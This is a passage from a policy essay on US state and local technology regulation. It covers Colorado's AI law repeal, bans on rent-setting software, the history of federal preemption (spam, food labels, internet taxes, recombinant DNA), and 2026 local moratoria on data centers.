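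They also explain most of the replacement's content. Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) credits many of the replacement's provisions to the governor's group, which had published its proposal before xAI sued. Even Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original law, had changed his mind. He told CBS News (2026), "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

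The effect of federal pressure is harder to measure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws among the concerns behind the repeal, along with the European Union's agreement in May to delay its own AI Act. The European decision came too late to influence the working group. The lawsuit may have mattered more, because it changed what would happen if legislators failed to agree. Before April, a deadlock would have let the 2024 law take effect on June 30, which gave consumer advocates a reason to hold out. Once Weiser promised not to enforce the law and the court froze penalties, a deadlock would have left them with a law that nobody could use.

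That probably made agreement easier, but the legislature would have faced the June deadline anyway, and the 34 to 1 vote suggests that few members still wanted to defend the original law. The state repealed it under several kinds of pressure, and no federal law preempted it. The federal campaign continued after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 proposal still singled out the old law.

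### Virginia vetoes a copy and Texas rewrites one

Virginia came closest to copying Colorado's 2024 law. Its Democratic legislature narrowly passed a similar bill with a somewhat smaller scope in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. Youngkin argued that the bill would burden startups, which cannot afford large legal departments, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and misuse of data. Virginia had given other states a milder privacy law to copy, but with this bill vetoed, a state that wanted to follow Colorado in 2025 had only a law that Colorado itself was trying to change.

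Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, proposed duties for high-risk systems in late 2024, then dropped most of them after businesses and conservative groups objected. The version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, to encourage self-harm or crime, or to produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

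Colorado's 2024 law and the Texas AI law differ most on intent. Suppose a bank's software rejects Black applicants twice as often as equally creditworthy white ones, though nobody at the bank intended it. Colorado's law would have required the bank to take reasonable care to prevent this. Under the Texas law, the disparity alone would not prove a violation, although federal lending law might still apply.

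The Texas law also overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI systems, so Austin could not pass its own version of New York City's audit law. Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban after voters had passed it. The state overrode local AI rules when its cities had passed few, if any, so it lost the chance to see how such rules would work.

### How software sets rents

The best-known rent-setting software comes from RealPage, a Texas company. In the versions that led to the bans, landlords sent RealPage detailed data about their apartments, including the rents tenants actually paid, which are often lower than advertised rents. The software combined this with data from other landlords, estimated demand, and recommended a rent for each available apartment, usually every day. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the software could also apply it automatically, and RealPage's advisers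 encouraged landlords to follow it.

The shared data matters because a landlord who raises rents normally risks losing tenants to the building next door. Take a building with 100 apartments that are all let at $2,000 a month, for a total of $200,000:

| | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Rent stays at $2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| Rent rises to $2,150, competitors' rents stay the same | 85 | $182,750 |
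| Rent rises to $2,150, competitors' rents rise too | 95 | $204,250 |

The rent increase is profitable only if competitors raise their rents too. If landlords agreed to this directly, it would be illegal price fixing. The dispute is over whether they are also fixing prices when they each give private data to the same company and follow its advice. RealPage denies this, saying that its customers make their own decisions and that its software also recommends lower rents when demand is weak.

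ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, drew wide attention to the software in October 2022, and tenants soon filed dozens of lawsuits. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage under federal antitrust law. That December, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the software cost tenants in affected buildings an average of $70 a month. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the increase at about $25 a month. The White House figure came from an administration that was suing the company, and both estimates depend on assumptions about how landlords would otherwise have competed. But they gave legislators an estimate of the harm in dollars, which neither New York City's audit law nor Colorado's 2024 law could offer.

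### From San Francisco to two states

In the summer of 2024, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first local ban on selling or using software that sets rents or manages vacancies using competitors' nonpublic data. Landlords can still use a spreadsheet, or software that uses only data from their own buildings and public listings. Philadelphia passed a similar ban that fall, and Minneapolis, Berkeley, San Diego, Jersey City and Seattle followed in 2025.

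In October 2025, New York and California enacted laws on pricing algorithms within ten days of each other. New York strengthened the cities' rule by adding a ban on rent-setting algorithms to its antitrust law. The ban covers software that collects information from two or more landlords and recommends rents or lease terms. It goes further than San Francisco's because it applies even if that information is public. California's law covers pricing software in every industry, but its ban is weaker for rents because a company breaks it only by using the software as part of an agreement to restrain trade or by coercing someone to adopt the software's prices.

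This looks like a snowball effect, which Shipan and Volden's smoking study would predict in states with professional legislatures, like these two. But the cities may have had less influence than the timing suggests. State legislators had begun proposing bans before San Francisco acted, and cities and states were responding to the same reporting and lawsuits. Colorado's legislature passed a ban in 2025 without any local ban to build on, but Governor Polis vetoed it, partly because he thought landlords could use such software to find and fill vacancies.

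RealPage has fought the bans on free-speech grounds, suing Berkeley in April 2025 and New York State that November. It argued that its recommendations are speech and that a government cannot forbid it to give advice based on lawful data. The suit led Berkeley to postpone its ordinance without a court ruling. By the end of 2025, no court had struck down a rent-software ban under the First Amendment.

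The First Amendment argument is serious. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy data on doctors' prescriptions, because the law burdened speech. But courts have long held that the First Amendment does not protect price-fixing agreements just because people make them with words. San Francisco's ban is easier to defend on this basis, since exchanging private data resembles what a cartel does. New York's is more open to challenge because it also restricts advice based on public data.

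RealPage had less success avoiding the antitrust case. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department that would bar its software from using competitors' nonpublic data less than a year old to recommend rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement makes the city bans less necessary, but it also supports their central idea, because the Trump administration, which joined xAI against Colorado five months later, accepted that the government could restrict sharing recent nonpublic data through rent software.

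### Why the rent rule traveled further

A narrow target helped the rent bans, mostly by limiting the number of opponents. RealPage and large landlords fought them, but the hospitals, banks, insurers and employers that had a stake in Colorado's 2024 law had no reason to. A narrow target was not enough on its own, since New York City's hiring law also had one and did not spread.

The harm from rent-setting software was also easier to see than the harm from hiring software. Tenants know what they pay, and many had watched their rents rise quickly. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether software made the decision, let alone whether it would have treated someone of another race differently. New York City's audits could have revealed such differences, but the law let employers decide whether it applied to them and gave them good reasons to stay silent.

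Antitrust law probably made the most difference. Price fixing was already illegal, so supporters could present a ban as closing a loophole. New York and California could also write the rule into statutes that officials and courts knew how to use. Discrimination was already illegal too, but the hiring law did not specify what an employer should do about a bad audit, and Colorado tried to add a system of prevention to the existing prohibitions. That system required companies to predict and document harms across eight areas of life before anyone had complained.

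## When Congress overrides state technology laws, and when it does not

Congress has not overridden any of the state laws on privacy, hiring software or rent setting. It has overridden other state technology laws, usually after the affected companies asked it to. In some cases, those companies had previously spent years opposing any federal rule on the subject.

### Why companies start asking for federal rules

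The best-known explanation comes from the history of air pollution law. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Elliott, Ackerman and Millian concluded that Congress passed air pollution laws in the 1960s, when environmental groups were too weak to win them, because carmakers and coal producers wanted federal protection from state and city rules. Carmakers resisted federal exhaust standards until California set its own and other states threatened to follow. They accepted federal standards in 1965, and in 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own standards for new cars.

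The argument has four steps:

1. While no government regulates a product, companies oppose regulation at every level, because any rule would cost them something.
2. One state passes a rule, and others prepare rules that are stricter or simply different.
3. A company that sells the same product nationwide must either make several versions of it or follow the strictest rule everywhere.
4. The company now compares a federal law with the state laws it would displace, instead of with no law at all. It will support a federal law that costs it less, as long as that law preempts the states.

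The last step depends on how likely the state rules are to take effect. Suppose a federal rule would cost a company $10 million a year, and the state rules would cost it $30 million. If the company thinks the state rules have a 20% chance of taking effect, their expected cost is $6 million, and it will keep fighting regulation everywhere. If it thinks the chance is 50%, their expected cost is $15 million, and the federal rule is cheaper.

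DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007) applied this reasoning to climate change and added that environmental groups and the states that have already acted also want a federal law, because it would spread the cost and cover the states that have done nothing. Industry wants what the article calls "defensive preemption." Both sides therefore ask Congress for a law at the same time, but they disagree over whether it should set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The article describes a "sweet spot" for federal action, when state laws have alarmed industry but still disappoint environmentalists.

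If the theory is right, companies should change their position after states act, and their interest should peak shortly before a costly state law takes effect. The federal rule should be weaker than the strictest state rule and should work as a ceiling. Even a small state should be able to start this process if companies can't easily sell a separate version of the product there.

But the theory explains what companies ask for better than what Congress does. The House passed a climate bill in 2009, and it died in the Senate. Jason Scott Johnston's *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* attributes that failure to the losses most states would have suffered from a climate law in the short and medium term. On air pollution, by contrast, older industrial states were already moving toward regulation and gained an advantage when Congress imposed minimum standards on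 their less developed rivals. If Johnston is right, an industry's request succeeds only when enough members of Congress can grant it without hurting their own states.

### Spam: a federal law arrives on the same day

In September 2003, California passed a spam law far stricter than most other states' laws. Starting January 1, 2004, it would have barred companies from emailing advertisements to Californians who had neither agreed to receive them nor done business with the company. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so a careful national retailer would have had to get consent from everyone.

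The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group for advertisers, resisted a federal spam law until October 2002, when about half of the states had already passed their own. The Senate approved the CAN-SPAM Act 97 to 0 a month after California's governor signed that state's own spam law. President George W. Bush signed it on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on January 1, the day California's law was due to start.

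| | California's 2003 law | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | Consent or an existing business relationship | Nothing |
| After the recipient objects | Past customers can opt out | The sender must stop within 10 business days |
| Who can sue | Recipients, email providers and the attorney general | Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers |
| Damages | $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident | In suits by states, up to $250 per message, usually capped at $2 million |

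The federal law also requires accurate sender information, an honest subject line and a postal address. It preempts state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. Californians can therefore still sue over a deceptive email advertisement, but not merely because it was unsolicited.

Spam kept growing after the federal law took effect. It made up about 60% of all email at the time, according to the filtering company Brightmail, and close to 90% by 2009, according to the security company Symantec. MX Logic, another filtering company, reported that about 97% of unsolicited commercial email in 2004 did not comply with the act. Spam's share fell below half again only in 2015, after years of better filters and police action against networks of hijacked computers.

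These figures do not show that California's law would have worked better. Spammers who ignored the requirement to give a postal address would also have ignored a requirement to get consent, and many were outside the country. California's law would mainly have affected companies with a known address and money to pay damages, and those companies wanted Congress to override it. The case fits the theory closely, from the advertisers' change of position to the final date.

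### Vermont's food label lasts four weeks

Food companies spent more than $40 million to defeat a 2012 ballot measure in California that would have required labels on genetically modified food. The next campaigns were in New England, where Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws that never took effect. Neither legislature wanted to act alone, so Connecticut's 2013 law would take effect only after four other states had passed similar ones. One of the four had to border Connecticut, and those in the Northeast needed a combined population of more than 20 million. Maine's law, signed in January 2014, would take effect only once five adjoining states, including Maine, had passed labeling laws. The House in New Hampshire, the only state that borders Maine, rejected a labeling bill that same month.

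A 2014 Vermont law required many packaged foods to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" starting July 1, 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 per day for each product. Vermont had about 625,000 people, but food companies ship through regional warehouses and could not easily keep unlabeled boxes off the state's shelves.

The companies first tried to get preemption without a mandatory federal label. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have overridden state labeling laws and left labels voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, with 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Two days later General Mills said it would put Vermont's label on its products nationwide, and several other large food companies announced similar plans. With Vermont's deadline approaching, the industry accepted a mandatory federal disclosure in exchange for preemption. Congress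 passed a bill on those terms in mid-July, and President Barack Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

The federal law preempted state labeling rules immediately, but companies did not have to follow the federal rule until January 2022, so for more than five years no government in the United States required a label on bioengineered food. The federal rule lets a company print the word "bioengineered," a symbol, or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The law gives the Agriculture Department no power to fine a company or recall its products, so the department can only publish the results of its audits. The department's 2018 regulations also left out highly refined ingredients with no detectable modified DNA, such as many cooking oils and sugars. The Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that this exclusion was unlawful.

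The triggers in Connecticut and Maine protected those states from lawsuits and the disadvantages of acting first, but they also meant that food companies faced no labeling requirement there that they needed Congress to override. Vermont got a national rule weaker than its own, but a year earlier the industry had wanted no mandatory label at all.

### Internet taxes: three years become permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 fits the theory less well because companies never asked for federal regulation. They wanted Congress to bar states from taxing internet access and from imposing taxes that fell only on online commerce, and Congress did so for three years. Ordinary sales tax still applied to online purchases, although people often assume the act exempted them. Many shoppers avoided that tax because of a separate Supreme Court ruling, which the Court overturned in 2018.

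Supporters presented the bar as a pause while the industry was young and a commission studied how to tax it. Congress renewed it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, letting it lapse twice along the way. Congress then passed several short extensions starting in 2014 and made the bar permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade law.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act made its ban on taxing internet access easier to renew by letting states that already had such taxes keep them. The governments with the most money at stake therefore had less reason to fight the ban, and the other states never came to depend on the revenue. Each time the ban was about to expire, supporters could warn voters of a new tax on their monthly bills, and opponents had to defend a tax that most people had never paid. In 2016, Congress gave the seven states that still had such taxes until June 30, 2020, to end them.

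The temporary federal bar on taxing internet access survived because large companies lobbied for each renewal and most voters liked the result, while California's temporary ban on facial recognition with police body cameras expired because no majority formed to renew it. A temporary bar on state laws can therefore last much longer than its text suggests, which matters for the three-year preemption of state AI laws in one 2026 federal proposal. The comparison is limited because untaxed internet access caused no accidents or scandals that could have turned voters against the bar.

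### The fear behind the Cambridge moratorium

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some university experiments with *recombinant DNA*, genetic material combined from different organisms. This was years before anyone sold a product made with recombinant DNA, so it is the closest American precedent for a local limit on research itself. The universities asked Congress to override local rules, as the theory predicts, but Congress never did.

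By the early 1970s scientists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different organisms and put the result into a bacterium, often *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the main fear, that an altered microbe might spread disease more easily or resist antibiotics, and then escape from the laboratory. The first alarm came in 1971 over a plan to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a gut bacterium. The virus could make human cells behave like tumor cells. The scientist who proposed the experiment postponed it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 study for Congress.

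Scientists restricted their own research before any government did. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most work could continue with safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on these safeguards on June 23, 1976.

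The NIH guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by risk. Physical containment ran from P1, for organisms considered harmless, to P4, which required airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. Researchers also had to use biological containment, which meant weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). But the guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded, so a company using its own money could ignore them. NIH's main penalty for violations was to withdraw funding.

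### A citizen board and a city ordinance

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. The Cambridge City Council held its first hearing on the day NIH released the guidelines. At a second hearing, on July 7, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, published that year by the activist group Science for the People. Less risky experiments could continue. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Harvard and MIT agreed to stop their P3 work. The council later extended the moratorium until February 1977.

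The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to consider whether P3 research could harm public health. The City of Cambridge listed nine members, although later accounts give seven or eight. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a former city councillor and a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news outlet. The board met twice a week for four months and heard scientists on both sides. In December it recommended letting the research go ahead, with a few safeguards beyond NIH's.

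The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by 9 votes to 0 on February 7. Its main terms were:

- Every recombinant DNA experiment in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for it.
- P3 experiments had to use one of the more heavily weakened strains of bacteria.
- Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether any were surviving in workers' intestines.
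- A new city committee would review all proposals and inspect laboratories.
- Nobody could carry out experiments that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with those weakened strains.
- Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The ordinance ended the pause on P3 research but permanently banned the most hazardous experiments. It also limited the effect of any loosening of federal rules, because experiments that NIH later moved to a lower level of containment needed the city committee's approval.

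*Red Tape and DNA*, an article by Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that workers in a Harvard laboratory said the moratorium had kept them from pursuing a discovery that University of California scientists made in the spring of 1977. No one can check that claim, but it made many Harvard professors determined not to let a city council stop them again.

### What other places copied

Princeton, Amherst, and the California cities of Berkeley and Emeryville passed their own ordinances or resolutions, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. The Office of Technology Assessment called the state laws the most comprehensive. Cambridge Day counts eight other cities and two states in total. Berkeley's ordinance required private researchers to follow the NIH guidelines, and the study describes the other local measures as similar.

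The board's compromise therefore spread, rather than the moratorium. The other cities were mainly regulating privately funded work, which NIH had left uncovered. Their rules also referred to the same federal document, so a scientist who moved from Princeton to Berkeley would have found much the same requirements. This common standard came from a federal agency that had no power to impose it on everyone, whereas state privacy laws later became similar because legislatures copied a model bill.

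### The bills to override local rules

In early 1977, a federal law on recombinant DNA work seemed almost certain. A committee of federal agencies had found that no existing statute, or combination of statutes, clearly covered all such work. In April, NIH director Donald Fredrickson told a Senate subcommittee that the agencies wanted a new law to license laboratories and register projects (Fredrickson 1977, *Summary Statement*). His staff had drafted the first and most modest of at least twelve bills that members of Congress introduced between 1976 and 1979. That bill's main purpose was to preempt local rules for a limited time.

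Preemption soon became the hardest issue. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, whose health subcommittee handled the Senate bills, wanted to let communities set stricter standards. A geneticist at the Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) objected in an April letter to Kennedy, arguing that if every locality held the debate again, scientists would never know what counted as a reasonable standard of safety. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, by contrast, feared that Congress would "put the cities and towns out of business," as Dahl reported in May in *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire*.

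Harvard lobbied hard for preemption. With two other universities, it formed Friends of DNA, a group that sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, the chairman of the House Commerce Committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Committee staff found errors in the draft and wrote their own, which restored the strong clause. A congressional aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* called the result "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form."

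Under the House bills, a city could keep a requirement if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research*, a legal article written while the bills were pending, warned that courts usually demand strict proof of necessity. Cambridge would have had trouble meeting that test. To keep its rule on monitoring workers' intestines, for example, it might have had to prove that the rule prevented a real danger before anyone had fallen ill.

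The bill's definitions mattered as much as its preemption clause. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo by Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the legislation, explains why the drafters defined recombinant DNA broadly. If the definition left out a type of experiment, states and cities could still regulate it. If the definition covered the experiment and federal officials then exempted it as harmless, the exemption would also preempt local rules. A broad definition could therefore leave some experiments unregulated by any government.

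### Why Congress passed nothing

The House Commerce Committee approved a recombinant DNA bill in March 1978, Chira reported in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*. The bill went no further, and the Senate did not pass one either.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the bills had lost momentum by the end of 1977. First, NIH had broadened its advisory committee and given it clearer duties, which made the existing system look more adequate. Second, scientists had come to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. Experiments suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no danger to people, and new work indicated that bacteria and higher organisms exchange genes in nature anyway. Specialists in infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 also found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Third, scientists organized a campaign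 against the stricter bills, especially Kennedy's.

Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. It would also have let cities impose stricter rules, so scientists would have had to follow new federal rules without gaining any protection from local ones. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that the bill was advancing just as some of the people who first raised the alarm became convinced that the research was safe.

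Zimmerman put more of the blame on confusion. In the memo, Zimmerman wrote that everyone agreed the safety standards should be the NIH guidelines, but that the bills contained so much administrative detail that members buried them in amendments, and that the most vocal scientists did not understand administrative law. Zimmerman had worked on the bills and so had a reason to think the objections mistaken. The memo proposed a simple two-year law applying the guidelines to everyone, with fines of $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed the proposal, but it did not work either. Zimmerman had predicted that preemption would be the one part to cause intense debate, with universities on one side and environmental groups on the other.

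That dispute probably would not have killed the bill if either side had badly needed a law. Harvard wanted protection from Cambridge, but Cambridge had ended its moratorium in February 1977, and Time described its new standards as only slightly stricter than those of NIH. A White House official told Chira that the city had found a workable compromise and that the administration would hate to override it. Researchers could now work in Cambridge, so the expected burden of local rules had fallen. The burden of a federal law had not, and preemption was no longer worth accepting a licensing system.

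On June 1, 1978, Kennedy and five other senators acknowledged in a letter that a law was unlikely to pass and urged the administration to use the powers it already had. The revised guidelines of December 1978 eased containment requirements for most experiments. They also reserved a fifth of the seats on each institution's safety committee for members of the public from outside the institution, and opened most of the committees' records to the public. Cambridge had required at least one such outsider nearly two years earlier.

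The NIH guidelines remained voluntary for companies. The Office of Technology Assessment saw little local activity in early 1981, but it warned that cities and states might become active again if NIH abolished them. Later that year, The Christian Science Monitor's *Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering* reported that two Massachusetts communities had already acted to restrict biotechnology companies and that Boston was considering doing the same. Residents felt unprotected without local rules. Cambridge also updated its ordinance to deal with private companies.

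The ordinance is still in force. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993), changes to the federal definition of recombinant DNA apply in the city automatically unless the health commissioner acts within sixty days, so the city now follows NIH more readily than it did in 1977. About 130 biotechnology companies hold permits there. The head of the city's safety committee told Cambridge Day that clear local rules helped attract Biogen, one of the first such companies there, in the early 1980s. The presence of Harvard and MIT probably mattered more, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

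### What separated the overrides from the failure

The people who faced state or local rules wanted preemption in all four cases. They differed in how much they stood to gain from it and what they would have had to accept in return:

| | Without a federal law | Price of the federal law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Lawsuits at $1,000 per message from a fixed date | A few duties most companies could easily meet | Override in 2003 |
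| Food labels | Vermont's label from a fixed date | A disclosure that companies could put behind a scannable code | Override in 2016 |
| Internet taxes | New state taxes each time the bar expired | Nothing | Override in 1998, permanent in 2016 |
| Recombinant DNA | Local rules close to the NIH guidelines | Licensing, inspections and fines | No law |

Whether Congress overrode state laws seems to have depended most on how much the state and federal rules differed. Advertisers and food companies could exchange a costly state rule for a cheap federal one, while universities would have exchanged a mild local rule for a federal bureaucracy. A large difference is not enough if supporters of the state laws can demand major concessions for giving them up, such as the right to sue included in the failed federal privacy bills.

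Deadlines also helped Congress act on spam and food labels. Members who might have held out for better terms had to consider what would happen when the state laws were due to take effect, on January 1 for spam and July 1 for food labels. In the DNA case, the only emergency was over before the main bills reached a vote in committee. Delay then helped the opponents of legislation, because each month without an accident made the hazard look smaller. An accident in 1977 could have increased support for legislation, and the House bill was far enough along for Congress to pass it quickly.

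Control of the bill also mattered. Kennedy supported local rules and had influence over the Senate legislation, much as Nancy Pelosi later did over the House privacy bill. Vermont's defenders could block a bill with voluntary labels in the Senate, but a bill with mandatory labels drew away enough of their Democratic votes to pass.

Finally, in the DNA case, NIH could set a national standard without Congress because it paid for most of the research, and cities could adopt that standard by reference. No federal agency had similar funding leverage over spammers or food companies, and none has it over the companies that pay for their own AI research. Even for DNA, the arrangement was weakest where private money was replacing federal grants, and new local rules appeared there in 1981.

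## Local moratoria on data centers

Companies train and run frontier models in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers. Local governments control the zoning approval and building permits that data centers need. A city may therefore be able to stop OpenAI from building one, even though it can't tell OpenAI how to train a model.

By October 2026 nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned data centers or passed a moratorium on them, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Only about 90 local governments had adopted gas bans four years after the first one.

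### Savannah's 155-day pause

On July 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a $20 billion data center campus in Effingham County, Georgia, about half an hour's drive from downtown Savannah. The county's zoning code allowed data centers "by right" on land for heavy industry, so the use needed no special approval. County officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and residents learned of the project only when OpenAI announced it. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown* that Savannah wanted to avoid a similar controversy.

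Its council took up a moratorium on August 27, as City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) records, and the city was soon one of about 40 municipalities with one, according to Magtoto (2026), in *Savannah puts data centers on ice*. The draft ordinance that the City of Savannah attached to the agenda rests on the home rule and zoning powers that Georgia gives its cities. Its main terms are:

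- City staff may not accept, process or approve applications for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Applications already filed keep their filing dates but have to wait.
- Nobody may convert a warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center.
- Developers may not split a project to stay under the limit. If one company plans two 8-megawatt data centers 500 feet apart, the city counts them as one of 16 megawatts.
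- A project may continue if it already has a building permit and the owner has spent substantial money relying on it. Some conversions also qualify on the basis of a signed contract.
- The city manager can make an exception only if the owner proves, among other things, that the pause would leave the land with no economically viable use.

The draft contradicts itself about small data centers in large warehouses. One clause covers conversions of any electrical capacity, and another exempts every data center under 10 megawatts.

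The legal argument for a moratorium is that a city needs time to write permanent rules, which is why Savannah's draft ordinance orders a study of water, power, roads, noise and zoning. That argument also limits how long a pause can last, because an open-ended one would look less like planning and more like a taking of private property, for which the city might owe compensation. Savannah's moratorium lasts 155 days, and the council can extend it once, by up to 60 days, if the study is unfinished. If it took effect on August 27, it would expire automatically on January 29, 2027, or on March 30 with the full extension. Days on which a court has blocked the ordinance do not count toward the time limit.

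The draft also disclaims any power over electricity generation or supply, because the state's Public Service Commission regulates utilities and could otherwise claim that state law preempts the ordinance. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, has suggested a permanent rule requiring the planning commission and the council to review each large data center. The city could then reject individual projects without a ban.

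### What happens when a moratorium ends

Local moratoria on data centers vary widely in length and scope. Milton, Georgia, passed one for 30 days (WSB-TV, *Metro area city council votes unanimously to enact 30-day data center moratorium*, 2026), while Little Rock has drafted one for 18 months (City of Little Rock, *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium*). A draft from Norman, Oklahoma, would pause only data centers whose cooling systems use more than 250,000 gallons of drinking water a day (City of Norman, *Ordinance No. 2526-70*).

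Cities often extend their moratoria on data centers. In November 2026, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to the end of June 2027, and Marietta, Georgia, extended its own through 2027, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). Some governments adopt permanent bans. Urbano (2026) reported in *Data Centers* that Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first in September. Others struggle to agree on permanent rules. Marshalltown, Iowa, passed a four-month moratorium in August, and in November its council debated new zoning rules for more than three hours before sending part of them back to its planning commission.

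Memphis has the most direct stake in frontier AI because Elon Musk's Colossus data center is there. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that council member JB Smiley Jr. proposed a moratorium after learning from social media that Musk's company was already building another site. The proposal exempted existing data centers. An 18-month version failed on a 6 to 6 vote in October, and the council instead voted 7 to 5 for a 135-day pause.

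Memphis also had money at stake. Under an agreement on Colossus, a quarter of the tax revenue goes to neighborhoods within five miles. That came to $3.3 million in fiscal year 2026, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

### How quickly the moratoriums spread

No official count of local data center moratoriums exists, and the unofficial counts measure different things. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, by an investor who runs a public tracker, counts only moratoriums still in force. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) gives a total since 2023 that includes permanent bans.

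| 2026 | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| April | Interconnected | 55 in force |
| June | Chang | More than 300 since 2023, most of them passed in 2026 |
| Summer | Interconnected | 183 in force |
| October | KGTV | Nearly 500 communities |

Competition between neighbors probably sped up the spread of moratoriums, although it had slowed the spread of smoking laws. Many residents would prefer that a data center go to the next county, so when that county passes a moratorium, they have a reason to want one too, before developers turn to their own town. Several local governments near Savannah passed moratoriums within weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

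Advocacy groups also helped, much as the ACLU had with facial recognition. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026) is a guide for local officials who want to stop or restrict data centers. It adapts a toolkit with sample language by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

Local governments now often act before anyone has proposed a project, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Boise, Idaho, had no applications for what it calls "mega data centers" when it paused them on November 10. A week earlier, midterm voters had backed tighter controls almost everywhere they were on the ballot. According to a Ballotpedia count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), 46 of the 47 local measures decided in 2026 by November 4 went against the industry.

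### Electricity, water and AI itself

The official reasons are mostly about the buildings. Savannah's draft lists water use, strain on the power grid, constant noise from cooling equipment, waste heat, fumes from diesel generators, construction traffic and the loss of industrial space. Residents elsewhere also fear higher electricity bills.

Savannah's reasons do not include the risks of AI. This makes legal sense, since zoning deals with the effects of a land use, and those are much the same whether the servers train a frontier model or store photographs. But opposition to AI companies is part of the campaign. The Local Progress guide calls the construction boom a "corporate power grab" and objects to companies putting AI into every part of life. Residents who dislike AI and residents who worry about the water supply can support the same ordinance, so the votes don't show how much of the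 opposition is to AI.

### Maine and New York try statewide pauses

Maine came close to passing the first statewide moratorium in April 2026. Its legislature approved a bill to stop state and local permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay (Maine governor's office, 2026). The project promised at least 100 permanent jobs, and local officials supported it.

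The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). The bill would also have taken power from local governments, because a statewide pause stops even towns that want a data center.

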